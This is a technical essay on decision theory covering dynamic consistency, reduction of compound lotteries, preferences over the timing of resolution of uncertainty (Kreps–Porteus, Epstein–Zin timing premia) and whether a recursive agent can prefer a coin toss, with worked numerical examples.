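Sarin and Wakker argued that Segal's approach has to abandon something more basic than the multiplication of probabilities. In their example, an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. An analyst can draw the decision tree with the weather first, with the crowd first, or with a single chance point that has four branches. Sarin and Wakker proved that independence follows if the vendor folds back and all three trees must give the same ranking of the possible profits. The proof doesn't multiply probabilities, and it works even when they are unknown.

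If the weather is resolved first, folding back means that the ranking of warm-day profits cannot depend on cold-day profits. If the crowd is resolved first, the ranking of big-crowd profits cannot depend on small-crowd profits. These two groups of profits overlap, since a day can be both warm and crowded. By a theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968, it follows that for every event, the ranking of profits within the event must not depend on profits outside it. This is the version of independence that applies when probabilities are not given.

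The disappointment-averse agent fails the test in this invented example. Warm and cold weather are equally likely, as are big and small crowds, and the weather has no effect on the crowd. The vendor earns 45 on any cold day. On a warm day it earns 90 from a big crowd and nothing from a small one. The agent values an even chance of two prizes at a third of the higher prize plus two thirds of the lower.

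| What the vendor learns first | Certainty equivalents after the first stage | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| The weather | Warm 30, cold 45 | 35 |
| The size of the crowd | Big 60, small 15 | 30 |
| Everything at once | None | 36 |

The vendor could easily make one two-stage tree agree with the single four-branch chance point. Sarin and Wakker note that it could use any increasing functions at the three chance points of the weather-first tree, then value the four-branch version by the combined formula. Independence follows only if the crowd-first tree must agree as well.

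They think the demand is reasonable in decision analysis, where the analyst often chooses the order of two chance points arbitrarily, though they allow that the order could affect how experimental subjects see a problem. Their objection is strong if the order is only the analyst's way of drawing the tree, but weaker if the vendor actually hears the forecast at breakfast and sees the crowd at noon. A recursive agent needs to know the actual order of events, because otherwise it has three answers to the same question.

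### Weaker substitutes for reduction

Segal proposed several compound dominance axioms that let an agent reject reduction while keeping some of its appeal. They rest on first-order stochastic dominance. A one-stage lottery dominates another in this sense if, for every prize level, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level. The upper set of a lottery X contains the lotteries that dominate X, and the lower set contains those that X dominates. Segal's axioms compare compound lotteries by the probability that their first stages assign to these sets.

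In its simplest form, such an axiom could require the agent to like P at least as much as Q whenever P gives at least as much probability as Q to the upper set of every X. This often leaves two lotteries unranked. For example, one lottery might toss a coin and give a ticket with a 50% chance of 100 on heads and nothing on tails, while another gives a ticket with a 25% chance of 100 for certain. Reduction makes them equally good. The coin toss has a 50% chance of delivering a ticket at least as good as a 40% chance of 100, which the other lottery never delivers. But the other lottery always delivers a ticket at least as good as a 20% chance of 100, and the coin toss does so only half the time. Neither dominates, so the axiom allows the agent to prefer either.

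The axiom does have force when the tickets differ in more than one respect. Consider two fair tosses:

- **Toss 1:** heads gives an even chance of 100 or nothing, and tails gives 40 for sure.
- **Toss 2:** heads gives an even chance of 100 or 40, and tails gives an even chance of 40 or nothing.

Both tosses lead to 100 with probability 25%, 40 with probability 50% and nothing otherwise. The heads ticket in toss 2 dominates both tickets in toss 1, and the tails ticket in toss 2 dominates any lottery that both tickets in toss 1 dominate. Toss 2 therefore gives at least as much probability to every upper set, so the upper-set axiom ranks it at least as high as toss 1. A matching axiom for lower sets, which favours putting less probability on them, ranks toss 1 at least as high as toss 2. An agent that accepts both axioms must be indifferent between the tosses, as reduction would require. The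 disappointment-averse agent values toss 1 at 35.6 and toss 2 at 28.9, so it violates the upper-set axiom.

Segal derived expected utility without assuming reduction, using dominance axioms that are all strictly weaker than reduction. He also derived rank-dependent utility, which he called anticipated utility. In that model, prizes are ranked from worst to best, and an increasing function g is applied to their cumulative probabilities. A prize's weight is g of the probability of getting that prize or worse, minus g of the probability of getting something worse. When g leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is expected utility. Segal concluded that rank dependence is, to a certain extent, a natural extension of expected utility.

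### Which models can an agent use at every stage?

Sarin and Wakker (1998) proposed a condition called sequential consistency. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) restates it as requiring an agent to commit to one family of preferences and keep using that family after learning that any relevant event has happened. The condition is independent of dynamic consistency, since an agent might carry out every plan while switching between families of preferences, or keep to one family and abandon its plans.

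Sarin and Wakker found that the multiple-priors family can satisfy sequential consistency, dynamic consistency and consequentialism together. An agent with multiple priors holds a set of possible probability assignments and values each option by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. By contrast, rank-dependent models and models that satisfy betweenness, such as disappointment aversion, can meet all three conditions only if they depart from expected utility in at most one stage.

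Choice with multiple priors is dynamically consistent only if the set of priors has the right structure. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in an unknown proportion. A bet pays 90 if the ball drawn is red, and utility is money. The probability of red is one third in every possible urn, so the bet is worth 30. Now suppose the agent first learns whether the ball is green. If it is not green, the worst case is that the other 60 balls are all blue, so the probability of red is one third and the bet is worth 30. Before the agent learns this, the worst case is that the 60 balls are all green, so the probability that the ball is not green is only one third. Folding back therefore values the bet at 10, because it combines the first-step probability from one urn with the second-step probability from another, although no single urn has both.

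In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) call a set of priors rectangular if it includes every combination of this sort. They proved that an agent with multiple-priors preferences at every point is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. They credit Sarin and Wakker with noticing, in a special setting, that a rectangular set is enough.

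An agent can always enlarge its set of priors until it is rectangular, but in the urn this means acting as if the probability of red could be as low as one ninth, even though it knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency may be limiting. Their result also takes the order of the news as given, so the ice-cream vendor's problem also arises with multiple priors. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found a condition similar to rectangularity for a model that averages over the possible priors instead of taking the worst.

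Rank-dependent models have no such remedy, because folding back changes the ranks. When the vendor learns the weather first, the 45 from a cold day is the better of the two first-stage results, since a warm day is worth only 30 to the disappointment-averse agent. Among the final profits, 45 is in the middle, so a rank-dependent model will generally weight it differently in the two calculations.

Stomper and Vierø (2015), in *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency*, worked out when the calculations agree. Their concern was practical, because analysts routinely value financial options by folding back a tree of possible prices. They considered an agent that learns which of two events has happened and stays within the rank-dependent family. Two conditions are necessary and sufficient for folding back to give the same value as the one-stage formula:

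1. Every outcome in one event must be at least as good as every outcome in the other, so the news cannot disturb the ranking.
2. After the better event, the agent must value what remains as if the other event would have brought the worst possible outcome. After the worse event, it must do so as if the other would have brought the best.

Stomper and Vierø consider these conditions so restrictive that they call the theorem an impossibility result. Even when the conditions hold, the agent has to use a new probability-weighting function after the news.

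Segal's representation avoids these limits because it requires less. Sarin and Wakker require the agent's ranking of whole plans by their final outcomes to belong to the same family as its later rankings. Segal's agent applies V to the tickets and then again to their certainty equivalents, and the combined calculation need not belong to V's family or any other familiar one. For the vendor who learns the weather first, applying V twice gives 35, while applying it once to the final odds gives 36. Requiring the two calculations to agree would restore reduction, which together with compound independence implies expected utility.

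## How can an agent care about when it learns the outcome?

An agent with time neutrality does not mind whether all its uncertainty resolves in the first stage or all of it in the second. Other agents care about the date itself. A job applicant may want to hear today about a post that starts next year, even if the answer would change nothing the applicant does in the meantime. (Whether news should come gradually or all at once, the subject of Dillenberger's work, is a separate matter.)

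Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents who care when a lottery's uncertainty resolves. No single utility function over streams of payoffs can describe such agents' choices, because two lotteries can give every stream the same probability and differ only in when the agent learns the outcome.

### Temporal lotteries

A temporal lottery specifies what the agent receives and learns at each date. *Risk and Time*, a set of MIT lecture slides, builds temporal lotteries backward from the last date. At the last date, a temporal lottery is an ordinary lottery over that date's payoffs. One date earlier, it is a lottery over pairs, each containing a payoff at that date and a last-date lottery. The same step repeats back to the first date. The agent chooses only once, at the beginning, so early news cannot improve any later decision.

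Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives two examples. In both, the agent consumes 1 at date 0 and 5 at date 1, then either 10 or nothing at date 2, with equal chances. The agent learns what it will get at date 2 at date 1 in one example and only at date 2 in the other.

Kreps and Porteus's agent satisfies two main conditions:

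- **Independence at each date.** The ordinary independence axiom holds for mixtures that resolve on the same date.
- **Consistency across dates.** If the agent will prefer one continuation to another tomorrow, it prefers today to be heading for that one, as long as today's payoff is the same.

By independence, an expected utility ranks the lotteries that resolve tomorrow. By consistency, that number is all the agent needs to know about the future when it chooses today. Independence today then makes it take an expectation again. In the version where past payoffs do not affect later preferences, the result is the recursion

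Uₜ = Wₜ(zₜ, E[Uₜ₊₁]),

where zₜ is the payoff at date t and Wₜ increases in its second argument. Today's value of a temporal lottery is the expectation of Uₜ. The agent multiplies out probabilities within a date but not necessarily across dates, so the model needs an answer to a question in the slides: "How long is a period?" *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, a 2026 paper, uses the same recursion without a calendar. It applies it to outcomes with several dimensions and infers from the agent's choices which dimension comes first.

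### A coin tossed today or tomorrow

The ticket has a 50% chance of paying 100 tomorrow. Tomorrow's utility is the square root of the money, so winning gives a utility of 10 and losing gives 0. Today's payoff is zero in either case, and W turns tomorrow's expected utility into today's value.

If the toss happens today, the agent learns at once whether tomorrow's utility will be 10 or 0, and today's value is the average of W(10) and W(0). If the toss happens tomorrow, today's value is W(5). The table gives each value as the sure payment tomorrow that the agent would find just as good.

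| W(v) | Shape | Toss today | Toss tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| v² | Convex | 50 | 25 |
| v | Linear | 25 | 25 |
| √v | Concave | 6.25 | 25 |

For the convex agent, the early toss has value (100 + 0)/2 = 50 and the late toss has value 5² = 25. The average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so this agent never prefers to wait. For a concave function, the inequality is reversed. Kreps and Porteus proved that an agent prefers early resolution for every risk exactly when Wₜ is convex in tomorrow's value at every date, and late resolution exactly when it is concave.

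If Wₜ is linear in tomorrow's value, taking the expectation before or after applying Wₜ gives the same result. The agent then values a temporal lottery by the expected utility of its payoff streams, regardless of when it learns the outcome.

The convex agent is less averse to risks that resolve today than to risks that resolve tomorrow. When the outcomes are money, it is risk-neutral about today's toss and uses square-root utility for tomorrow's. Segal's version of the model has these two utility functions, one for each stage.

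### Epstein–Zin preferences

Most applications of this theory are in economics, where the attraction was not timing at all. In the usual discounted expected-utility model, the curvature of one utility function sets both how much the agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, used the recursion to loosen that link. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, write it as

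Uₜ^ρ = (1 − β)cₜ^ρ + β[E(Uₜ₊₁^α)]^(ρ/α).

- **cₜ** is consumption at date t.
- **Uₜ** is the value of everything from date t on, expressed as the constant level of consumption that would be equally good.
- **β**, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future.
- **ρ**, which is below 1, governs the attitude to uneven consumption. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily the agent moves consumption between dates.
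- **α**, also below 1 and not zero, governs the attitude to risk. Relative risk aversion (RRA) is 1 − α.

When ρ is zero, the formula uses logarithms instead. When α equals ρ, it reduces to discounted expected utility.

To find this agent's attitude to timing, measure value by V = U^α/α, so that the agent takes a plain expectation of tomorrow's V. Call that expectation x, and let μ be the sure level of tomorrow's U that would give the same x. Differentiating the formula gives

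dVₜ/dx = β(μ/Uₜ)^(ρ − α).

When x rises, μ rises too. Uₜ rises by a smaller proportion, because part of it comes from today's consumption, which has not changed. So μ/Uₜ goes up. If ρ is greater than α, the slope goes up with it, which makes today's value convex in tomorrow's. The agent therefore prefers early resolution exactly when 1 − α > 1 − ρ, or in economists' terms when

RRA > 1/EIS.

The two parameters that set an agent's risk aversion and its willingness to shift consumption over time therefore also determine whether it prefers to learn outcomes early or late. A modeler who chooses them may not notice that they imply this preference.

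*Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) finds no conclusive experimental evidence on whether people prefer to learn outcomes early or late, and suggests that the answer depends on context. People may prefer early news when every outcome is tolerable, but late news when some are terrible. The paper studies a manager who decides when to replace bus engines. Replacing an engine costs money now but settles early whether it will fail, so the manager's preference about timing may affect how long the old engines stay in use.

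### News the agent can use

The discussion so far leaves out the ordinary reason for wanting to know early, which is to plan. *Risk and Time* illustrates this reason with an agent that has standard expected utility. The agent will have an income of 98 or 178, with equal chances, to spend over two periods, and it must choose its first-period spending before it learns the income. Its utility in each period is ln(z + 1), where z is its spending in that period. Its best first-period spending is 59.

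If the agent learned its income first, it would spend either 49 or 89 in each period, depending on the income. The uncertain income would then be as good as a sure income of about 132, compared with about 127 when the news comes late. The difference of about 5 is the planning value of early news.

An observer who saw only this agent's choices between uncertain incomes would also think that it violated independence. The agent finds the uncertain income and a sure 127 equally good, but it finds an even chance of one or the other worse than either. This is because it would spend about 63 in the first period with the sure 127 and 59 with the uncertain income, but with the even chance it has to choose one amount without knowing which income it has.

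Kreps and Porteus meant an intrinsic preference about timing, one that remains even when early news has no use. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, illustrate the difference between intrinsic and practical reasons with a possible promotion that would raise someone's salary in a few years. A person who can borrow may want to know now whether they will get it, so they can spend more now. If someone with no savings and no credit still wants to know now, the preference looks intrinsic.

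A person who prefers early news may be using it in ways an observer cannot see, such as choosing furniture to suit a richer or poorer future, or preparing mentally. Ergin and Sarver proved that any preference for early resolution that satisfies their axioms can be described as if the agent took a hidden action after the first news arrived and before the second. Choices among lotteries therefore cannot prove that a taste for early news is intrinsic.

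The reason an agent cares about timing still matters for policy. In Ergin and Sarver's example of a school-matching system, an earlier match helps families who want to choose a house near the right school. It doesn't help families who only want to avoid ranking schools that will turn out to be closed to them, because they need to know which schools are open to them before they submit a ranking.

### How much would such an agent pay?

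In 2004, Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron used Epstein–Zin preferences to explain why shares have paid so much more than safe assets. In their long-run risks model, small changes in consumption growth last for years. An agent that dislikes late-resolving risk demands a high return for holding shares exposed to those changes.

Epstein and colleagues asked how much consumption such an agent would give up to have all the risk in its lifetime consumption resolved next month, if the risk itself stayed the same and the agent could not act on the news. The timing premium is the largest fraction of its consumption that the agent would give up, now and in every later period.

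| Model of consumption | RRA | EIS | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run risks, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% |
| Long-run risks, changing volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% |
| Independent growth each month | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 6.8% or 9.5% |
| Rare disasters, independent | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, persistent risk | 3 | 1 | 42% |

The agent in the second row would give up 48% or 57% of its consumption to eliminate all risk, and about half as much just to learn the outcome sooner.

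Persistence explains most of the difference between the models. When the EIS is 1 and volatility is constant, the premium is

1 − exp[(α/2) × β²σ²/(1 − β²) × (1 + φ²β²/(1 − βa)²)],

where σ is the monthly volatility of consumption growth, φ scales the shocks to its trend, and a is the share of the trend that survives from one month to the next. With Bansal and Yaron's values (β = 0.998, σ = 0.0078, φ = 0.044, a = 0.979) and an RRA of 10, the premium is 27%. In the last bracket, the 1 comes from shocks that do not persist and the other term, about 3.7, from those that do.

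Epstein and colleagues find premia of this size implausible because they see no reason for anyone to give up a quarter of their consumption for information they cannot use. They concede that this judgement is subjective. But Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott used similar introspection to set an upper limit of 10 on plausible risk aversion, and most papers on long-run risks stay within that limit.

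Relief from anxiety does not fit the model as an explanation for a high premium. If waiting made an agent anxious, the payment it required for bearing a given risk would depend on how long it still had to wait, so it might change its plans as the date approached. Recursive preferences rule out such changes. A hidden planning problem could justify some premium, but Epstein and colleagues want a concrete account of the problem before they believe it could justify a large one.

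Choosing better parameters is also difficult. A small premium requires an EIS close to 1/RRA, which is 0.1 when the RRA is 10. But in the long-run risks model, an EIS below 1 makes the safe interest rate too high or too volatile.

*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) also calls the premium arguably too high, but notes that most applications do not explicitly use the timing of news. Economists can therefore define preferences over lotteries on whole consumption paths. These lotteries do not specify when the agent learns the outcome, so the premium is zero by construction, though the paper does not claim that zero is the right answer.

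Stanca keeps the preference for early information and asks how it interacts with persistence. In gamble A, one coin toss at date 1 fixes consumption at 1 forever or 0 forever. In gamble B, a new toss each period gives 1 or 0. The agent learns everything early under A, but good and bad periods can offset each other under B. Epstein–Zin agents who prefer early information still choose B, so high stock returns arise because they dislike persistent risk, despite their preference for early information. But under standard parameters, they would also pay an unreasonable amount to remove the persistence. Stanca proposes a more flexible formula that partly separates risk aversion from the preference for early information.

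Direct measurements are rare. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) summarises an experiment that Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer published in 2022. About 40% of the subjects were indifferent to timing. The experimenters also measured each subject's attitudes to risk and time and used the Epstein–Zin formula to predict the premium. The predictions correlated negatively with what the subjects would pay, which is more direct evidence against the formula than introspection.

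### Timing without expected utility

Kreps and Porteus assumed independence at each date, so their agent cannot make the choices in the Allais paradox when the lotteries resolve at the same time. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution of Uncertainty*, dropped that assumption and asked which preferences dynamic consistency still allows.

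They first considered an agent that is always indifferent to whether a toss between two lotteries happens at date 1 or date 2. This condition is stronger than time neutrality because the lotteries may themselves be risky, and it amounts to reduction across dates. Together with consistency, it implies expected utility at every later date, by the same argument that shows reduction and compound independence imply expected utility in Segal's setting.

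It is reasonable to care about the timing of some news but not all news. Chew and Epstein describe a doctoral student whose exams have been marked and who is about to leave for a month in France, with the holiday already paid for. The student may well care whether the result comes before or after the trip. Suppose instead that one of two equally attractive universities has offered the student a job, and the student does not yet know which. Many people who care when they get the exam result would not mind waiting to learn which university made the offer.

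Chew and Epstein therefore tried a weaker condition, under which the agent ignores timing only when the two lotteries are equally good. If m and m′ are two such lotteries, consistency implies that an early toss between them is as good as m for certain, and the weaker timing condition implies that a late toss is as good as an early one. So a single draw from a mixture of m and m′ is as good as either lottery. This property is called betweenness, and disappointment-averse agents satisfy it. They can fold back, make the Allais choices, and be indifferent to when they learn which of two equally good lotteries they face.

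Another weaker assumption lets the agent care about timing everywhere, as long as every early toss has an equally good late toss with different odds. This also leads to betweenness. If the required change in the odds depends only on how good the two lotteries are, the agent again has expected utility preferences at each later date and follows Kreps and Porteus's recursion.

Epstein and colleagues found that replacing expected utility with disappointment aversion raises the timing premium in the model with independent growth and an EIS of 1. If an Epstein–Zin agent and a disappointment-averse agent put the same value on one month's risk, the disappointment-averse agent's premium is roughly twice as large. If they instead put the same value on all future growth risk resolved at once, the premium is 0.9% for an Epstein–Zin agent with an RRA of 2 and about 23% for its disappointment-averse counterpart.

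This agent is indifferent to when a single toss takes place, because shifting or scaling the possible values of log value shifts or scales their certainty equivalent by the same amount. But it would pay to learn all the outcomes at once rather than gradually. The thought experiment changes both when the news arrives and how many stages it arrives in, so a high premium need not reflect impatience for news.

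### Consistency, timing and separate attitudes

Economists want a model in which the agent sticks to its plans, is indifferent to when it learns the outcome, and has attitudes to time and risk that can be set separately. Kubler and colleagues explain why the standard models cannot, in general, have all three properties. Kreps and Porteus had proved that indifference to timing turns their recursion into expected utility, which ties the attitudes to time and risk together.

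| Model | Keeps its plans | Indifferent to timing | Separate attitudes to time and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected utility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epstein–Zin | Yes | Only if RRA = 1/EIS | Yes, but together they fix the attitude to timing |
| Date-by-date certainty equivalents | Not in general | Yes | Yes |

Larry Selden and Ivan Stux proposed the last model in 1978. For each future date, the agent finds the certainty equivalent of that date's consumption as seen from today, then values the resulting stream as if it were certain. Only the odds of consumption at each date matter, so the agent doesn't care when it learns the outcome.

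This example shows how such an agent abandons a plan. Suppose the agent is indifferent to when it consumes and evaluates risk with a square-root utility function. A coin lands at date 2. Tails gives 100 at date 2 and nothing at date 3. After heads, the agent can take 64 at date 2 or wait for 100 at date 3.

1. If it plans to take the 64, date 2 brings 64 or 100, with a certainty equivalent of 81. Date 3 brings nothing. The total is 81.
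2. If it plans to wait, each date brings an even chance of 100 or nothing, with a certainty equivalent of 25. The total is 50.
3. It plans to take the 64. But after heads no risk remains, and 100 is more than 64, so it waits.

The plan to wait gives a total of 100 whichever way the coin falls. The agent misses this because it evaluates each date separately.

Kubler and colleagues found conditions under which the problem disappears. The agent has constant EIS and RRA, and each period it divides its wealth between consumption and a portfolio of assets. Its choices are time-consistent if and only if the certainty-equivalent return on its best portfolio in each period doesn't depend on what happened earlier, though the return may differ between periods. The agent then saves the same fraction of its wealth, in the same mix of assets, after good news and bad, so it has no reason to revise its plan.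 The condition holds if the distribution of returns in each period is independent of earlier events.

In these circumstances the agent also buys exactly what an Epstein–Zin agent with the same EIS and RRA would buy. The two still value early news differently, but no portfolio lets them choose between early and late resolution, so an economist who observes only their purchases cannot tell which agent would pay a timing premium.

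The condition generally fails when growth is persistent, which is where the premia were highest. Kubler and colleagues estimate the welfare loss from inconsistency in a simple two-state market by comparing a resolute agent with a sophisticated one. With an RRA of 10, the loss is very small for an EIS up to 0.5, about 1% up to 0.75, and about 4% at 1.5. They warn against comparing these losses directly with a timing premium of 29%, which is much larger, because the two calculations use different models of risk.

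### What monotonicity adds

The agent that valued a certain total of 100 at only 50 also violates monotonicity, the requirement that if one plan gives a better consumption stream than another in every state of the world, it must be the better plan. Chew and Epstein (1990), in *Nonexpected Utility Preferences in a Temporal Framework*, proved that monotonicity and recursivity together imply expected utility when the agent ranks probability distributions over consumption streams, its ranking of certain streams is additive, and scaling all consumption up or down never changes its preferences. They kept monotonicity and gave up recursivity, the reverse of Epstein and Zin's earlier choice.

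Epstein and Zin's choice can make their agent prefer a plan that gives less total utility whatever happens. Suppose α is half of ρ and there is no discounting. The agent then values an uncertain tomorrow by averaging the square roots of the possible utilities and squaring the result. One plan gives 144 units of utility today and then 0 or 25 tomorrow with equal chances, which the agent values at 144 + 6.25 = 150.25. Another gives nothing today and then 140 or 165 with equal chances, which it values at 152.2. It picks the second plan, although the total is 4 lower in either case.

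Temporal lotteries allow some preferences that fall between these positions. *On Monotone Recursive Preferences* (Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand, 2017) characterises all preferences over these lotteries that are both monotone and recursive. Requiring both properties rules out several models in the style of Epstein, Zin and Weil, but not risk-sensitive preferences, which apply an exponential function to tomorrow's value.

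Bommier and colleagues also studied ambiguity, where the agent does not know the probabilities. They showed that the certainty equivalent it applies to tomorrow's value must be translation invariant, meaning that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) credit them with this result and show in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* that the certainty equivalent of a whole plan, taken at the start, must have the same property. The result holds for tomorrow's value because a sure gain of utility can be moved from today to tomorrow, and enlarged to offset discounting, without changing total discounted utility in any state. A monotone agent must be indifferent to this change. But the gain is now part of what the certainty equivalent evaluates, so the plan's value stays the same only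 if the certainty equivalent rises by exactly the enlarged gain. The square-root agent violates translation invariance because adding 140 to both outcomes makes it less averse to the gap between them.

Monotonicity does not make the agent indifferent to timing. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* gives a general condition for preferring early resolution:

βA((1 − β)y + βz) ≤ A(z),

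where y is today's utility, z is the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value, and A is the agent's absolute risk aversion at a given level of value. For a risk-averse agent with exponential preferences, A is a positive constant and β is below 1, so the condition always holds. The Epstein–Zin formula takes this exponential form when the EIS is 1, the case in which the long-run risks model gave premia of 20% and 27%.

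Marinacci and colleagues prove that an agent with monotone recursive preferences can value a plan in two equivalent ways. It can work out total discounted utility in every state and take a single certainty equivalent of those totals, or it can fold back one period at a time. The equation that links the two methods generalises the law of iterated expectations and Epstein and Schneider's rectangularity condition for sets of priors. An experimenter could therefore test for dynamic consistency by estimating how people value whole plans at the start and checking whether any one-period rule solves the equation. If one does, and the preferences have the required translation-invariant form, they are dynamically consistent.

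## Can such an agent still prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes?

In Machina's example, a mother would rather toss a coin to decide which of her two children gets a gift than give it outright to either one. An expected-utility agent cannot have this preference, because the expected utility of a toss lies between the utilities of its two outcomes. An agent that violates independence can, but if it also evaluates lotteries by folding back from the last stage to the first, whether it prefers the toss depends on when the coin lands.

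### A couple that prefers the toss

Scott Garrabrant, who writes on the foundations of rational agency, models a married couple as a single agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. The couple values a lottery by the geometric mean of the partners' expected utilities, which is the square root of their product:

V = √(E[u_Alice] × E[u_Bob]).

Garrabrant's general definition allows any number of utility functions with different weights. With only one, the agent maximises expected utility.

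Suppose Atlanta gives Alice a utility of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, and Boston does the reverse. Each city is worth √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 to the couple. A fair toss between the cities gives each partner an expected utility of 0.5, so it is worth √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

Dekel and colleagues describe the problem with such a preference. Once the coin lands on Atlanta, the couple has 0.3 for certain and would rather toss again. The problem is worse if one city is slightly better than the other. If Boston gives Bob only 0.8, moving there is worth 0.28 to the couple, while the toss is still worth 0.47. But if the coin lands on Boston, the couple would rather move to Atlanta, so they would overrule the coin even if they could not toss again.

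### Early and late tosses

Let A and B be two equally good final outcomes.

1. Suppose the toss between them happens in the first stage. By compound independence, swapping B for A on one side of the coin changes nothing. The result is a toss between A and A, which is simply A. An early toss is therefore worth exactly as much as A.
2. By time neutrality, a toss in the last stage is as good as the same toss in the first stage. A late toss is therefore worth exactly as much as A too.

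Dekel and colleagues use the first step in a proof about games. The second step and the later calculations for the couple are derived from the axioms and do not come from their paper or from Garrabrant.

An agent that strictly prefers the toss to either outcome must violate compound independence or time neutrality. A recursive agent satisfies compound independence, so it must violate time neutrality. The couple, for example, values a toss at 0.5 if it comes last and at 0.3 if another stage follows it, so they prefer late resolution. This preference comes from how they average each partner's prospects, not from impatience or dread. They average only within the last stage, and an early toss is already resolved by then.

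The couple also needs a rule for early tosses between options that are not equally good. Suppose it values such a toss at the average of the options' values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of √(xy) is at most the square root of the product of the averages of x and y, so this couple never prefers to resolve a lottery early.

With money prizes the conflict cannot arise, because two equally good sums are the same sum. The couple's outcomes have two dimensions, so two different outcomes can be equally good. The couple finds Atlanta exactly as good as a place that gives each partner 0.3, but replacing Atlanta with that place in a late toss against Boston lowers the value of the toss from 0.5 to 0.35.

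The conflict also depends on A and B being certain. Time neutrality does not make an early toss between risky lotteries equivalent to a single draw with the same final odds. For example, a rank-dependent agent that is optimistic about money might value a chance p of a prize x at √p × x. It would then find 50 for sure and a 25% chance of 100 equally good. If it tosses a coin between them and then draws, folding back gives a value of 50. If a single draw determines the prize, the mixture is worth about 57, and under time neutrality it is worth the same whether that draw happens in the first stage or the second.

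A pessimistic agent of the same type has the opposite preference. In *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, Doody considers agents that follow Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a rank-dependent theory. Agents that are risk-averse in Buchak's sense often rank a coin toss between two equally good options below either option. Compound independence removes this penalty when the toss is a separate stage, because the toss is then exactly as good as either option.

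The order matters in games too, where a player may need to randomise to stay unpredictable. Dekel and colleagues compare two ways in which a player with compound independence might picture a game:

- **Her own coin lands first.** She is indifferent between randomising and playing any of the moves she mixes, so she is willing to play whichever one comes up. If both players see the game this way, it always has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing her own.
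- **Her own coin lands last.** She may strictly like or dislike randomising, and an equilibrium may not exist. Dekel and colleagues construct a game without one, in which one player counts only the worse half of her possible payoffs.

The two pictures lead to the same equilibria in every game only if the players maximise expected utility.

In *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016) found a parallel result for ambiguity, where probabilities are unknown. A dynamically consistent agent can strictly prefer some coin tosses that resolve after the ambiguity, but must be indifferent to tosses that resolve before it. Howard Raiffa had suggested in 1961 that people who dislike ambiguity should like to randomise. Suppose an urn contains between 25% and 75% red balls, the rest are black, and correctly guessing the colour of a drawn ball pays 100. An agent that assumes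 the worst values either guess at 25. If it lets a coin toss choose its guess after the ball is drawn, but before looking at it, it has a 50% chance of being right whatever the colour, which is worth 50.

### Tossing again

Give the couple two opportunities to toss:

- **Start (choice).** Move to Atlanta, move to Boston, or toss.
  - **First toss (chance).** The coin names a city.
    - **Either result (choice).** Accept it, or toss again.
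      - **Second toss (chance).** The coin names a city, and the couple moves there.

The recursive couple folds back:

1. The second toss comes last, so it is worth 0.5.
2. After the first toss, accepting the result is worth 0.3 and tossing again is worth 0.5. The couple would toss again whichever city came up.
3. The first toss therefore leads to 0.5 on either side and is worth 0.5 itself.

The couple plans to toss a coin, ignore the result, toss again and move accordingly. They then do so, which makes them dynamically consistent. But the first toss doesn't affect where they move, and if they had ten opportunities to toss, the first nine tosses wouldn't either.

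If the couple instead counts past risks, as Machina's mother does, it follows the result of the first toss. It also refuses Bob a second toss if he asks for one only because he lost the first. Under reduction, a plan to toss again only after Atlanta gives Boston a 75% chance. Alice's expected utility is then 0.3 and Bob's is 0.7. The couple values this at 0.46, less than the 0.5 it assigns to a single toss that both accept.

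If there is no limit on the number of tosses, the recursive couple can never get the 0.5. Whichever toss they plan to stop at, they will see the result and then have to choose whether to accept it. Every plan that stops therefore ends with a choice of a city worth 0.3, and folding back from there gives 0.3 at the start. The couple would pay to have a friend toss the coin and commit them to a house before telling them the result, because this removes the stage between the toss and the move. They don't need the friend to make them follow through, since they find the two cities equally good and would accept the result anyway.

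### What this does to fairness

People give at least two reasons for tossing a coin. The toss gives each person an equal chance, and afterwards the loser can be told "you had your chance". The couple with recursive preferences takes account of the first reason when the toss is the last stage, but never the second, because it disregards the chances a stage offered once that stage is over.

*Fairness, risk preferences and independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) distinguishes fairness in chances from fairness in outcomes. It proves that even a weak concern for fair chances conflicts with independence. It also shows that a rule that depends only on each person's expected utility does not reflect whether people do well together or at each other's expense. For example, one toss might give both partners 1 or both 0, while another gives 1 to one partner and 0 to the other. Each partner's expected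 utility is 0.5 in both cases, so if the toss comes last, the couple is indifferent between the two.

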